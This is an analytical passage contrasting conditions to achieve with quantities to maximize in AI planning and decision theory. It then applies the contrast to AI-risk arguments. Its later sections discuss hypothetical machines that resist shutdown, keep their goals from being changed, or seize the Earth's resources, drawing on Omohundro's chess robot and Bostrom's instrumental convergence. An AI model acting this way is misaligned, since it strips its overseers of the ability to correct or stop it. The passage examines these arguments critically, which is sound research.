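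### Goals as sets of constraints

Setting a minimum for a quantity turns it into a condition. Simon gives the example of a mobilization plan that must not use more labor or steel than the economy has. Any plan within those limits is feasible, and an optimal plan is a feasible one with the highest pay-off. If the planner only requires the pay-off to exceed a certain amount, that requirement is one more limit, and the planner doesn't need to check whether another plan would do better.

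The same method works for aims that have no common measure. Someone comparing jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness and prestige can set a minimum for each without deciding how much salary a better climate is worth. The drawback is that they would accept a job that barely meets all four minimums and reject one that is superb on three but slightly short on the fourth.

In 1964 Simon extended the idea to organizations. He argued that their decisions usually have to satisfy a whole set of constraints, and that it is more accurate to call the set the goal than any one constraint in it. A factory's production schedule, for instance, may have to keep customers supplied, stocks low and the workforce steady within a budget. People may call one of these the goal because they care about it most, or because they use it to come up with possible schedules, but the schedule still has to meet the others.

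Simon's interest in the question went back to a field study in Milwaukee in the 1930s, which he recalled in his Nobel lecture. Two public agencies ran the city's playgrounds together. They seemed to agree on the objectives but kept arguing over how to divide the money between maintenance and supervision. According to economics textbooks, they should have compared what an extra dollar achieved in each use. They had no way to measure that, so each used a more concrete goal instead. The public works administrator wanted a green space in a crowded city, and the recreation administrator wanted a place where children could play with adult guidance. Simon also pointed out that a company needs positive profits to survive, not the largest possible ones.

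Eilon, in *Goals and Constraints in Decision-making*, classified converting goals into constraints as a method of optimizing, which seems to contradict Simon. But whether a manager who does this is optimizing depends largely on how many goals are converted. A manager who sets minimum standards for quality and safety and then maximizes profit is optimizing within limits, while one who converts profit into a minimum too has nothing left to maximize.

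### Newell's principle of rationality

In the early 1980s, Allen Newell proposed describing intelligent systems at what he called the *knowledge level*, by what they know, want and can do rather than by their internal mechanism. People do this when they expect a friend to turn up at a restaurant because she knows where it is and said she would come. Newell connected knowledge, goals and actions with a *principle of rationality*: if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action.

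A goal in this sense is a state of affairs, and the principle has no notion of a best action. Newell contrasted it with laws of physics such as the principle of least time in optics, which pick out an extreme value. If two actions lead to the same goal, a supplementary rule selects both, so the four-step and six-step plans for the light switch would be equally acceptable. If an agent has two goals, another rule favors actions that serve both. An agent that also had the goal of minimizing effort would choose the four-step plan, but that second goal involves minimizing a quantity.

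These rules leave many choices undecided. There may be no action that serves both goals, or one goal may rule out the other. An action may also lead to a goal only with some probability. Newell accepted that preferences and expected values could settle some of these cases, but denied that any number of additions would produce a principle that always determines what an agent does.

Newell illustrated this with Frank Stockton's story "The Lady, or the Tiger?" A princess's lover has to open one of two doors. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other is a woman he will have to marry. The princess knows what is behind each door and signals which one he should choose. The story ends without revealing whether she has sent him to his death or to her rival. Newell argued that even a complete account of what she knows and wants might not be enough to predict which door she chose.

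A decision theorist could reply that a complete utility function would settle the agent's choice. Newell objected that such functions assume preferences that directly specify every choice, so they no longer explain an action by connecting a goal with knowledge of how to reach it. This is a fair objection to utilities that an observer infers from the agent's choices, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. It is weaker when somebody writes the function in advance, because a robot that earns ten points per box, for example, still needs to know how to get a box through a door.

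### Keeping a condition true, and giving up on one

The light-switch goal asks for something to become true. Other goals ask for something to stay true. If a plan takes the world through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the difference is:

- An achievement goal requires the final state sₙ to be in G.
- A *maintenance goal* requires every state from s₀ to sₙ to be in G.

A maintenance goal is also a condition, not a quantity. A thermostat that has to keep a room at 18 degrees or above meets its goal no better at 25 degrees than at 18. But it has to keep working for as long as the goal applies, so an agent that never stops acting is not necessarily maximizing anything.

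In STRIPS, an achievement goal and a maintenance goal are hard to tell apart once the goal is reached. Only the robot's own actions change the world, so a box delivered to room 2 stays there as long as the robot does nothing. In a real building, someone may take the box away. A robot with the achievement goal has finished by then, while one with the maintenance goal has to check on the box or prevent people from taking it.

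An agent may also need to abandon a goal it has not reached. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, set out conditions under which it can do so. They wanted specifications for artificial agents, and they drew on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intentions as plans to which people commit themselves. In words, their two central definitions are:

- An agent has an achievement goal if it believes the condition is false now and chooses that it be true later.
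- The goal is a *persistent goal* if the agent will not drop it before coming to believe either that the condition is true or that it never will be.

A robot with the persistent goal of getting the box into room 2 will try again if its wheels slip. A maximizing robot leaves the box as soon as another action has a higher expected utility, even if delivery is still possible.

An agent drops a persistent goal when it believes the goal has been achieved or never can be, and either belief may be false. If a faulty camera shows the box in room 2 when it isn't there, the robot stops too early. If the robot wrongly concludes that the door will never open, it gives up on a task it could have finished.

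Under the basic definition, the robot would keep trying to move the box even after its owner no longer wanted it moved. Cohen and Levesque also define a weaker commitment, in which the agent holds a goal relative to some further condition, such as the owner wanting the box in room 2. The agent can drop the goal when it believes this condition no longer holds.

In their theory, an agent does not have to intend every side effect it expects. A robot may expect to scratch the floor as it pushes a box, but if the floor is too hard to scratch, the robot won't look for another way to scratch it. The theory distinguishes the robot's goal from its side effects, but it doesn't require the robot to avoid scratching the floor.

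Munindar Singh later showed that the theory contained logical inconsistencies and allowed some absurd scenarios, and other researchers have revised its definitions. The basic definitions also treat belief as all or nothing, so a robot whose camera is right nine times out of ten would need another rule for how sure it has to be before it stops.

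## Can a condition to achieve be rewritten as a utility function?

The simplest way to turn an achievement goal into a utility function is to give every outcome that satisfies the goal a utility of 1 and every other outcome 0. The expected utility of a plan is then

EU(plan) = 1 × P(success | plan) + 0 × P(failure | plan) = P(success | plan)

which is just its probability of success. In a STRIPS world, where actions always have their described effects, every plan either succeeds or fails with certainty. All the successful plans score 1, so the six-step and four-step plans for the light switch are still equally good, and the translation has changed nothing.

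Rewriting the goal as this utility function changes a lot once actions can fail. A maximizer has to choose the plan most likely to succeed, even if that plan uses a thousand times the resources of the next one and is only slightly more reliable. The original goal required only that the box be in room 2, not that the plan have the greatest possible chance of getting it there.

Haddawy and Hanks (1998) report in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners* their earlier proof that only two-valued functions of this kind always rank plans by their probability of success. To see why, suppose that success is worth 10 if the robot saves fuel and 9 if it doesn't, and that failure is worth 0. A plan that wastes fuel but is certain to succeed scores 9. A plan that saves fuel but fails one time in twenty scores 9.5, so it ranks higher even though it is less reliable.

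### Two plans and three rules

Suppose the robot has two plans for delivering the box. Plan A succeeds with probability 0.90 and has a cost of 4. Plan B succeeds with probability 0.99 and has a cost of 40. A plan's cost is the same whether it succeeds or fails.

| Rule | Plan A | Plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility 1 for success, 0 for failure | 0.90 | 0.99 | B |
| 100 for success, minus the cost | 90 − 4 = 86 | 99 − 40 = 59 | A |
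| Accept the first plan with a probability above 0.85 | Passes | Passes | Whichever the planner finds first |

The choice under the middle rule depends on V, the value of success. Plan A scores 0.90V − 4 and plan B scores 0.99V − 40. The scores are equal when V is 400, and B is better above that. If V is below about 4.4, even plan A loses more than it gains on average, so the robot should leave the box where it is.

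Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, studied the same choice in terms of the penalty for failing. In one example, a person with an expensive concert ticket remembers on the day that the concert is in another city. A business jet would almost certainly arrive in time. A regular airline is much cheaper, but the traveler might miss a connection. Missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, so the traveler should take the airline. In the other example, a group is climbing Mount Everest, where failure can mean death and the climbers may regard the penalty as infinite. Every plan then has an infinite expected cost, because none is free of risk. The paper therefore proposes choosing the plans with the highest probability of success and, among those, the ones with the lowest cost.

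The two approaches agree once the finite penalty is high enough, which for plans A and B means 400. A 0-1 utility therefore makes a robot treat an ordinary delivery much as the climbers treat their lives, although the owner may have cared very little about the box. This utility is even less sensitive to cost than the Everest rule, since it doesn't favor the cheaper of two equally reliable plans.

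### A high enough probability

Several planners of the 1990s used a threshold instead. *An Algorithm for Probabilistic Planning* (Kushmerick, Hanks and Weld, 1994) describes one called BURIDAN. The user supplies a minimum probability of success, and BURIDAN returns the first plan it finds that meets it.

In their example, a robot has to pick up a block, and the plan must succeed with probability at least 0.9. The robot's gripper is dry with probability 0.7. A dry gripper picks up the block 95% of the time, and a wet one 50% of the time. Trying to pick up the block immediately succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.815, which is too low. BURIDAN then adds a step that dries a wet gripper 80% of the time. This raises the probability that the gripper is dry to 0.94 and the probability of success to 0.923, so the planner stops.

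A robot with a 0-1 utility could not stop there. In this model, the robot never drops a block it is already holding, so a further attempt to pick it up can only help. Without any drying, two attempts succeed with probability 0.923, three with 0.962 and ten with 0.9997. Another attempt always raises the probability, but no plan reaches 1. If attempts carry no penalty and the plan can be any length, there is no best plan. The same effect underlies the example of a robot told to fill a cauldron, discussed later in connection with shutdown.

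*Epsilon-Safe Planning* (Goldman and Boddy, 2013, written in 1994) also sets a threshold, requiring a plan to succeed with probability at least 1 − ε, where the user chooses ε. Goldman and Boddy took the idea from the engineering of risky systems, where people often can't or don't want to specify utilities and set a maximum failure rate instead. Such a planner can also leave unlikely events out of its plan once the rest of the plan is reliable enough.

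A threshold test can give the wrong answer if the probabilities are wrong. Goldman and Boddy give the example of a ski trip with a 0.1 probability of a blizzard. A road is clear with probability 0.999 in good weather and 0.1 in a blizzard, or about 0.91 overall. Suppose there are two resorts on separate roads, and the skier can try the second if the first road is blocked. If the roads were independent, the plan would succeed with probability 0.992. But one blizzard can block both, so the correct probability is 0.919. With ε set at 0.05, a planner that assumes independence would accept this plan when it should keep looking. Goldman and Boddy's simplest method assumes independence, but they also propose a more complex one that builds a model of the dependencies alongside the plan.

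### Finding the best plan by asking for a better one

You can also turn a maximizing problem into a series of achievement goals. You ask a planner for any plan that scores at least k. If it finds one, you raise k above that plan's score and ask again. When the planner reports that no such plan exists, the last one it found is the best.

Suppose A and B are the only plans, and success is worth 100. If we ask the planner for a plan that scores at least 0, it might return B, which scores 59. If we then ask for a score above 59, it returns A, which scores 86. If we ask for a score above 86, it reports failure, so A is the best plan. If the scores are whole numbers from 0 to 100, we can find the best plan in at most seven searches by setting each minimum score halfway through the remaining range.

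Each question is an ordinary achievement goal, but the system as a whole maximizes. Someone who examined only the planner would see a program that stops once it satisfies a condition, and might miss the loop that keeps raising the condition. The method needs a planner that can establish that no plan exists. A planner that runs forever on impossible problems, as TWEAK can, would never confirm that it had found the best plan. If scores have no upper limit, there may always be a higher k to try.

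Haddawy and Hanks describe a planner, PYRRHUS, that takes deadlines and the cost of resources into account, so it can't stop at the first plan that reaches the goal. For each unfinished plan, PYRRHUS calculates the highest score that any completion could have, and it drops the plan if this is below the score of the best plan found so far.

In tests on 13 cargo-delivery problems, whether finding the best plan took longer than finding any plan depended on the deadline. When the deadline was so early that every plan would miss it, PYRRHUS found the best plan faster than it could solve the ordinary problem of finding any plan. When the deadline was late enough for any short plan to meet it, finding the best plan always took longer. This is probably because an early deadline makes slow plans score badly, so the program can discard them sooner. Rules of thumb developed for ordinary planning helped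 in both cases, because a good plan found early sets a high score for other plans to beat.

### The hungry monkey

Feldman and Sproull made the first detailed attempt to combine the two approaches much earlier, in *Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence II* (1977). They wrote that AI and decision theory had developed as competing approaches, and used the monkey and bananas problem to show how a program could draw on both. The program outlines a plan using operators with preconditions, add lists and delete lists, then uses utilities to help choose between versions of the plan and improve them.

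In their version, each of four boxes is wooden with probability 0.8 and otherwise cardboard, which collapses when the monkey climbs on it. Eating the bananas adds 200 to the monkey's utility. For the best-placed box, walking to it subtracts 13, pushing it under the bananas 36, climbing 20 and the act of eating 5. The total is 200 − 74 = 126 if the box holds, and −69 if it collapses and the monkey gives up. The expected utility is therefore 0.8 × 126 + 0.2 × (−69) = 87.

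Feldman and Sproull then consider several ways to improve the plan:

| Version of the plan | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Use the best-placed box and give up if it collapses | 87 |
| If it collapses, clear it away and try another box | 96 |
| Thump the box before pushing it (costs 10, always right) | 88 |
| Inspect the box from a distance (costs 20, right 90% of the time) | 69 |
| Test boxes for free, with perfect accuracy | 121 |

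The monkey can thump the box to find out whether it is cardboard before pushing and climbing it. Pushing and climbing a cardboard box would waste 56 units of utility, and the chance that the box is cardboard is 0.2, so thumping saves an expected 11.2 units. Thumping itself lowers utility by 10, so it is just worth doing. Inspecting the box from a distance lowers utility by more than it saves. The best combination of tests and second attempts has an expected utility of 105.

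A monkey with a 0-1 utility, by contrast, would have no reason to thump the box, because the test reduces wasted effort without making any box stronger. It would also go on to the third and fourth boxes if the first two collapsed, however much effort that took, since four boxes give it a 0.998 chance of eating. It would never decide that the bananas weren't worth the trouble, whereas under Feldman and Sproull's costs, a monkey that plans to use only one box should not start if eating is worth less than about 91.

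They also calculate a limit on the value of further planning. For the plan with an expected utility of 96, they find that no improvement of the kind they consider could raise it above 104. More planning is therefore worth at most 8, and if it would reduce utility by more than that, the monkey should act. They admit that this rule is crude, because it uses the largest possible gain from planning instead of the expected gain. Simon's objection to optimizing with search costs applies here too.

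Feldman and Sproull thought some problems did not need utilities. A program that proves theorems may not have to find the shortest proof, so all its solutions are equally good. This was true of the Logic Theorist. They suggested that such a program could still choose which line of search to follow by estimating the effort each would take.

### Goals as preferences with all else equal

Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, argued that a 0-1 utility misrepresents what people mean by a goal. A monkey may get the bananas quickly or slowly, they may be fresh or rotten, and it may slip on a peel along the way, so many outcomes in which it has bananas are worse than many in which it has none.

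They proposed a weaker reading, in which a condition is a goal if the agent likes any outcome where it holds at least as much as an otherwise identical outcome where it doesn't. The monkey prefers having bananas to not having them if the time, effort and everything else are the same.

For the delivery robot, this means that success at a cost of 4 is better than failure at a cost of 4. That preference does not settle the choice between plans A and B, because they differ in cost as well as reliability. The goal is compatible with success having a value V of 5, 100 or 1,000, and if V is 1,000 the robot should choose B. A goal therefore does not determine a single utility function, and somebody has to supply the missing values. Goldman and Boddy mention this difficulty when explaining why they preferred thresholds, although they considered maximizing expected utility to be "in an ideal sense,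 the Right Thing".

Whether something counts as a goal can also depend on what else is true. Wellman and Doyle give the example of wearing a raincoat, which a person may prefer in the rain but not indoors, so it is not a goal in general. One solution is to make it a goal only when it rains. Another is to look for the deeper goal of staying dry.

Their definition also complicates subgoals. Someone may want a car to have its old tire off and its new tire on, but a car with only the old tire off is worse than one nobody has touched. A planner that splits the goal in two and treats each half as desirable in itself may therefore make things worse if it can achieve only one half. More generally, Wellman and Doyle point out that achieving a goal need not raise expected utility, because the action that achieves it may have bad side effects.

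They still saw practical advantages in goals. A goal narrows the search to actions relevant to it, and a program can stop once the state it has reached satisfies the goal. They regarded goals as a useful approximation to an agent's preferences and wanted a way to check when the approximation was safe.

### Deadlines and partial success

Most planning researchers kept the simpler approach. Haddawy and Hanks reviewed the proceedings of the AI Planning Systems conferences of 1992, 1994 and 1996 and found 67 papers that reported a planning algorithm and defined success clearly. In 55 of them, a plan's success depended only on whether the goal held at the end.

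Their own proposal keeps the goals but attaches numbers to them. In its simplest form, the utility of an outcome is

U = k₁U₁ + k₂U₂ + … + kₙUₙ + kᵣUᵣ

where each U₁ to Uₙ measures how far the outcome satisfies one goal, Uᵣ measures the resources used or gained, and the k's are weights. This assumes that the value of satisfying one goal doesn't depend on how far the others are satisfied. Where it does, as with a truck that is useful only if it is both loaded and fueled, the two conditions have to form a single goal.

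A utility function can give credit for partial success. Suppose somebody wants a block placed on top of a red block. Haddawy and Hanks assign a value of 1 to that outcome, 0.7 to placing it on a block of another color, and 0 to leaving it off every block. One plan is sure to put the block on a blue block. Another puts it on a red block with probability 0.6 and otherwise leaves it off every block. Under the strict goal, the blue plan scores 0 and the risky plan 0.6. With partial credit, the risky plan still scores 0.6, but the blue plan scores 0.7 and becomes the better choice.

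They treat deadlines similarly. In one example, a truck has to deliver four tons of tomatoes within 240 minutes. The value of a late delivery falls steadily until minute 280, after which it is worth nothing. There are 41 possible plans, which differ in the route, the type of truck and the number of trips. An open truck is quicker to load, but the mountain road crushes a fifth of its tomatoes. A second program, DRIPS, finds the plan with the highest expected utility by evaluating only 12 plans, some of which are outlines that each represent a group of plans. The best plan is to make two trips over the mountain in a closed truck.

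Haddawy and Hanks also describe a goal of delivering 100 tons, where partial loads count but anything above 100 tons has no value. An agent maximizing this utility function still has a reason to make full delivery more certain. If trucks can break down and the function ignores their cost, sending a spare one raises the expected utility.

By the end of the decade, many researchers were using *Markov decision processes*, or MDPs, a framework from operations research. An MDP specifies the possible states, the actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the rewards or costs. Its solution is usually a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) presents most AI planning models, including the classical one, as special cases of MDPs. Its example is an office robot that fetches coffee, delivers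 mail and tidies a laboratory. Mail keeps arriving and the laboratory keeps getting messy, so there may be no state in which the robot has finished.

This work still used conditions to achieve. In the class of MDPs that Kolobov and colleagues started from, the agent has to reach a goal state at the lowest expected cost. It can stop once it reaches the goal, and the cost determines how it should get there.

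### What the expected-utility theorem allows

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem represents a rational agent's consistent choices as the maximization of expected utility, but it doesn't restrict what the agent values. The utility function can be 1 if a condition is met and 0 otherwise, so the theorem doesn't show that a rational agent must pursue a quantity instead of a condition.

One of those rules, independence, concerns mixtures of gambles. If an agent prefers gamble A to gamble B, it should also prefer a coin toss between A and any third gamble C to a coin toss between B and C. Suppose a robot cares only about the probability that the box ends up in room 2, which is 0.9 under A, 0.6 under B and 0.2 under C. It prefers A to B, and it also prefers the mixture with A, which gives a probability of 0.55, to the mixture with B, which gives 0.4. A robot that cares about the average number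 of boxes delivered also satisfies independence, even if there is no limit to how many it could deliver. Haddawy and Hanks use both kinds of function. Their utility for a simple goal is 1 or 0, while PYRRHUS can have an unbounded utility for resources if it can keep gaining them.

The theorem does exclude some of the other rules in this section. Suppose a robot regards all gambles with more than a 0.85 chance of success as equally acceptable and all others as unacceptable. It is then indifferent between a certain success and a 0.9 chance. If both carry an additional one-in-ten risk of failure, the chances fall to 0.9 and 0.81, and only the first is still acceptable. The robot now prefers the first to the second, which violates independence.

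The Everest rule violates a different requirement, continuity. If success at a cost of 4 is better than success at a cost of 40, it should still be better with a small enough risk of failure. Under the Everest rule, any risk of failure, however small, stops it from being better. Both rules aim at a condition, but the theorem can't exclude them for that reason, because the 0-1 utility also aims at one.

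The theorem is even less restrictive if utilities apply to whole histories and not only to final states. Haddawy and Hanks define them over histories so that they can include deadlines and fuel. But a function over histories can give any behavior the highest utility. For example, the six-step STRIPS plan would be the best possible if the function assigned 1 to the history in which the robot climbs onto the box, climbs off again and eventually turns on the light, and 0 to every other history. The theorem alone therefore doesn't show that a robot will keep collecting boxes. Anyone who predicts this also has to show that the robot's utility continues to rise with the number of boxes.

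## Which kind of goal do the main arguments about AI risk use?

The expected-utility theorem allows almost any utility function, so anyone who argues that advanced AI would be dangerous has to specify the machine's goal separately. Some authors imagine a machine with a condition to make true, such as a finished proof, while others imagine one with a quantity to increase, such as the number of paperclips. Several use both kinds of goal, often without noting the difference.

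### A purpose and a proof

In a 1960 essay in *Science*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with need to be certain that they have given it the purpose "which we really desire". The computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes this sentence, the essay's best known, in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*.

A purpose in this sense can be either kind of goal. Wiener gives an example in which the goal is a quantity: a bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before anyone thought of stopping it. Russell adds the example of King Midas, whose goal was a condition, that whatever he touched should turn to gold. In both cases the request is carried out as stated, and the fault is in the request itself.

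Wiener assumed that people could not interfere with the machine in time. Later authors try to derive this from the machine's goal, arguing that a capable machine would have reason to stop people from interfering.

An example usually credited to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, takes a step in that direction. Someone asks a machine to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and it takes over the Earth's resources to build more computers for the task. The LessWrong forum entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* describes the idea only as possibly originating with Minsky, in slightly different words.

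Proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, is an achievement goal, like the goals of the Logic Theorist. An argument either is a valid proof or is not, and once a machine has proved the theorem, proving it again does nothing more to achieve the goal.

The danger therefore comes before the machine reaches its goal. The reasoning follows the same pattern as the parent's trip to nursery school in the 1959 paper on GPS. The machine lacks a proof, more computing power would help it find one, and building computers requires matter and energy. The goal includes no condition against taking these from people, just as the light-switch goal included none against damaging the vase.

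### What happened to the Riemann hypothesis

In August 2026, Anthropic described how an unreleased version of its AI model, Claude, had attempted the problem. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked it to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. None of its first 650 ideas worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. Claude raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%, but did not prove the hypothesis.

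The attempt didn't meet Sumner's condition, though it was a large advance when measured by the share of zeros on the line. That share can't replace the proof, because there are infinitely many zeros and even a share of 100% could leave some of them off the line.

Three months later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found the proof with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement at length. Alpöge recalls guiding the work to a promising approach, based on two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and says that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". He released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis,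 checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted the proof. Newell and Simon defined a problem by a test that a candidate solution passes or fails, and this is an especially clear example.

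The result shows that a machine can help prove the Riemann hypothesis without taking over the Earth's resources. But Minsky's example depends on what a machine would do if it could not find a proof with the resources it had, and the events of 2026 did not test that. There is also no sign that the proof was Claude's only final goal. Claude worked on it for months under an expert's guidance, and in August it had needed messages such as "keep going" to overcome its doubts that it could make progress. Anyone who wants to keep the example can replace the Riemann hypothesis with an open problem such as P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check.

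Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since around 2000, draws a different lesson. In a reaction that Mowshowitz quotes, he argues that the methods behind the proof should work for "anything you can definitely test", which includes making AI better at making AI. Here he is concerned with what AI can do, whatever its final goals are. Still, a goal that someone can definitely test is very close to an achievement goal.

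### States of the world with numbers attached

Yudkowsky had discussed the Riemann example 25 years earlier. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defines a goal as a mental image of a state of the world, or a set of states, that a mind acts to bring about. Its simplest example is a thermostat, which steers a room toward 73 degrees. An enormous number of physical arrangements fit the description "the house has a temperature of 73", so the goal is a set of states, like the set G of states that satisfy a planner's goal. A mind with goals compares the desired state with the actual one and chooses actions it predicts will bring the desired state about, much as GPS does.

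The goals in his account also have numbers, which he calls desirabilities. In his worked example, taking an action A has a desirability of 23.75 and not taking it has 8.94, so A is ahead by 14.81. Suppose that some event E has an 83% chance of leading to A. Then E becomes a subgoal with a desirability of

0.83 × 14.81 = 12.29

If the desirability of A later falls to 19, A's lead shrinks to 10.06 and the desirability of E falls to 8.35. GPS either pursues a subgoal or doesn't, without assigning it a degree of desirability.

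Yudkowsky calls a final goal a *supergoal* and regards subgoals as a way of saving computation. With enough computing power, a mind could drop subgoals and maximize expected utility, judging each action directly by how much it expects the action to fulfill the supergoal.

Yudkowsky analyzed the Riemann example using the distinction between supergoals and subgoals. If a machine is proving the Riemann hypothesis for someone who asked, the proof is a subgoal of helping that person. Converting the solar system into computers would kill that person, so it would defeat the supergoal. Yudkowsky compared this to putting your shoes on before your socks. A machine might still make this mistake if it failed to look far enough ahead, but he expected that a machine clever enough to convert the solar system would notice the problem.

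The more serious case is a machine whose only supergoal is the proof. Its programmer would have wanted the proof for some further reason but left that reason out of the machine's goals. Yudkowsky thought this would take "sheer gibbering stupidity", but he also remarked that people worried about controlling AI often made similar proposals. One way to include the reason is Cohen and Levesque's weaker kind of commitment, in which an agent holds a goal only while some further condition is true.

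Yudkowsky also describes *convergent subgoals*, which arise under many different supergoals. The most obvious is to become more effective. He says, however, that they arise only if the supergoal needs constant attention, or at least can be fulfilled to a higher degree if the machine keeps attending to it. He contrasts this with a "once-off" goal, which no later event can undo once the machine has fulfilled it, so the machine's continued existence then serves no purpose.

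This is close to the distinction between an achievement goal and a quantity, and he drew it more than a decade before the best-known books on AI risk. He also applies it to resources. Converting the solar system into computers is a convergent subgoal for supergoals that the machine can fulfill to a higher degree with more computing power. Even a tiny gain is enough reason to do this if nothing in the machine's goals favors leaving the solar system as it is.

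Proving the Riemann hypothesis looks like a once-off goal, because a proved theorem stays proved. A machine with this goal would have no reason to keep existing after it found the proof, but until then it would still have a reason to convert the solar system into computing hardware for the search.

In a footnote, Yudkowsky considers what happens to a mind that has fulfilled a once-off goal. Every action then has a desirability of zero, so the mind can no longer choose one by comparing them. He thinks the most likely outcomes are that it stops acting, keeps pursuing a leftover subgoal, or acts at random. STRIPS avoids this problem because it stops as soon as it can prove the goal.

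In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any advanced AI would develop what he called basic drives, including ones to protect itself and acquire resources. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, quotes his definition of drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro's main example is a chess-playing robot. Newell and Simon had used checkmate as an example of a condition, and a robot with the goal of winning one game would be finished at checkmate. Omohundro's robot also has the goal of playing future games. It therefore has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, since it would never play chess again, and to resist if its owners try to make it play checkers too, since it would play less chess.

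This goal is a quantity. Omohundro argues that we should expect advanced AI to have a utility function. Suppose a robot prefers room 1 to room 2, room 2 to room 3, and room 3 to room 1. It could keep moving to the room it likes better until its battery ran out, without ever being better off. Other agents could exploit such preferences, so a machine that can improve itself has reason to remove them. A machine with no such weaknesses would act as if it were maximizing expected utility. But a machine that assigned a utility of 1 to a finished proof and 0 to everything else would also avoid this waste, so the argument does not show that a machine's utility would depend on a quantity such as the number of chess games.

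His argument about resources has a similar gap. Nearly every goal takes space, time, matter or energy to achieve, and an agent can leave spare resources unused, so having more never makes it worse off. But to conclude that the agent will always seek more, the argument must also show that more would make it better off. More computing power could help a robot whose goal is to win as many games as possible. But if its goal is to win one game and it has already done so, extra computers are useful only if it could still be mistaken about the result.

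### Sand, pi and paperclips

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, turned these ideas into two general theses. The *orthogonality thesis* is that an agent's intelligence, whether high or low, puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals, because reaching them would improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations. Bostrom lists five such intermediate goals: preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology, and acquiring resources.

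Bostrom defines intelligence as something like "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", and deliberately leaves out the wisdom to choose good ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who considers a man irrational if he cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Bostrom takes no position on whether the man is irrational, but points out that he could still be excellent at planning, and so highly intelligent.

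GPS and STRIPS would have a small amount of intelligence in this sense, since they plan by means-ends analysis toward whatever goal a person supplies. STRIPS used the same operators to plan how to turn on a light, gather boxes and go to another room. Orthogonality was therefore built into these programs, at least for the tasks they could represent. However, Bostrom also describes the search as one for "instrumentally optimal plans and policies", whereas STRIPS looked for any plan that worked.

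His paper moves between conditions and quantities throughout:

| Passage in Bostrom's paper | Goal or wording | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Sample goal | Count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines | Condition |
| Sample goal | Calculate decimal places of pi indefinitely | Quantity |
| Sample goal | Maximize the number of paperclips | Quantity |
| Convergence thesis | Raise the chances of the goal being realized | Condition |
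| Self-preservation | Raise the probability of achieving the goal | Condition |
| Keeping goals unchanged | "Maximize the realization" of present final goals | Quantity |
| Improving one's own thinking | The special case of "fairly unbounded" final goals | Quantity |
| Making 32 paperclips | Maximize expected utility after making them | Condition, pursued by a maximizer |

The wording of the convergence thesis best fits the goal of counting the sand. The machine realizes that goal once it has the right count, and before then we can ask how likely it is to succeed. The pi goal can never be fully realized, because pi has infinitely many decimal places. If "have all the decimals" were a STRIPS goal, no plan would satisfy it. The paperclip goal has a final state only if there is a largest possible number of paperclips, and even then a machine that falls one short has done nearly as well. For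 the pi and paperclip goals, "realized" has to mean realized to a higher degree.

Bostrom does not comment on this shift. In his conclusion, he treats pi, paperclips and sand as three examples of the same danger. An agent with any of these final goals would in many situations have reason to acquire unlimited resources and, if possible, remove threats to itself. But he uses a quantity to describe when a cooperative machine turns on people, which is when it expects "a greater number of decimals of pi" from destroying humanity than from cooperating.

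In a footnote, he reaches the same conclusion for a goal that is a condition to be met. His example is an agent that has the goal of making 32 paperclips and has made them. If it maximizes expected utility, it can still use extra resources to check that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications, and then to check again. Each test adds less than the one before, but the agent keeps testing and acquiring resources for more tests as long as no other action has a higher expected utility.

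Suppose the agent is 99.9% sure that it has succeeded, and that each round of checking and correction removes nine-tenths of the remaining chance of failure. The first round raises the probability of success to 99.99%, the second to 99.999%, and so on without ever reaching 100%. If success is worth 1 and checking takes nothing away from that value, another round is always worth doing. If each round takes away 0.0005, only the first is worth doing, because it gains 0.0009 and the second gains just 0.00009. Bostrom explicitly assumes that the agent faces "no relevant cost".

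In this example, the goal is a condition, but the agent uses unlimited resources because it maximizes the probability that the condition is true. Given the same goal, STRIPS would stop once its world model contained 32 paperclips, and BURIDAN, which accepts a set probability of success, would stop once it reached that probability. The conclusion therefore depends on both the goal and how the agent pursues it.

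People who verify a proof face the same choice. Dozens of them compiled Alpöge's code, and after a day of work the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in it. More checks could have reduced the chance of a hidden error slightly further, but people have other uses for their time and computers.

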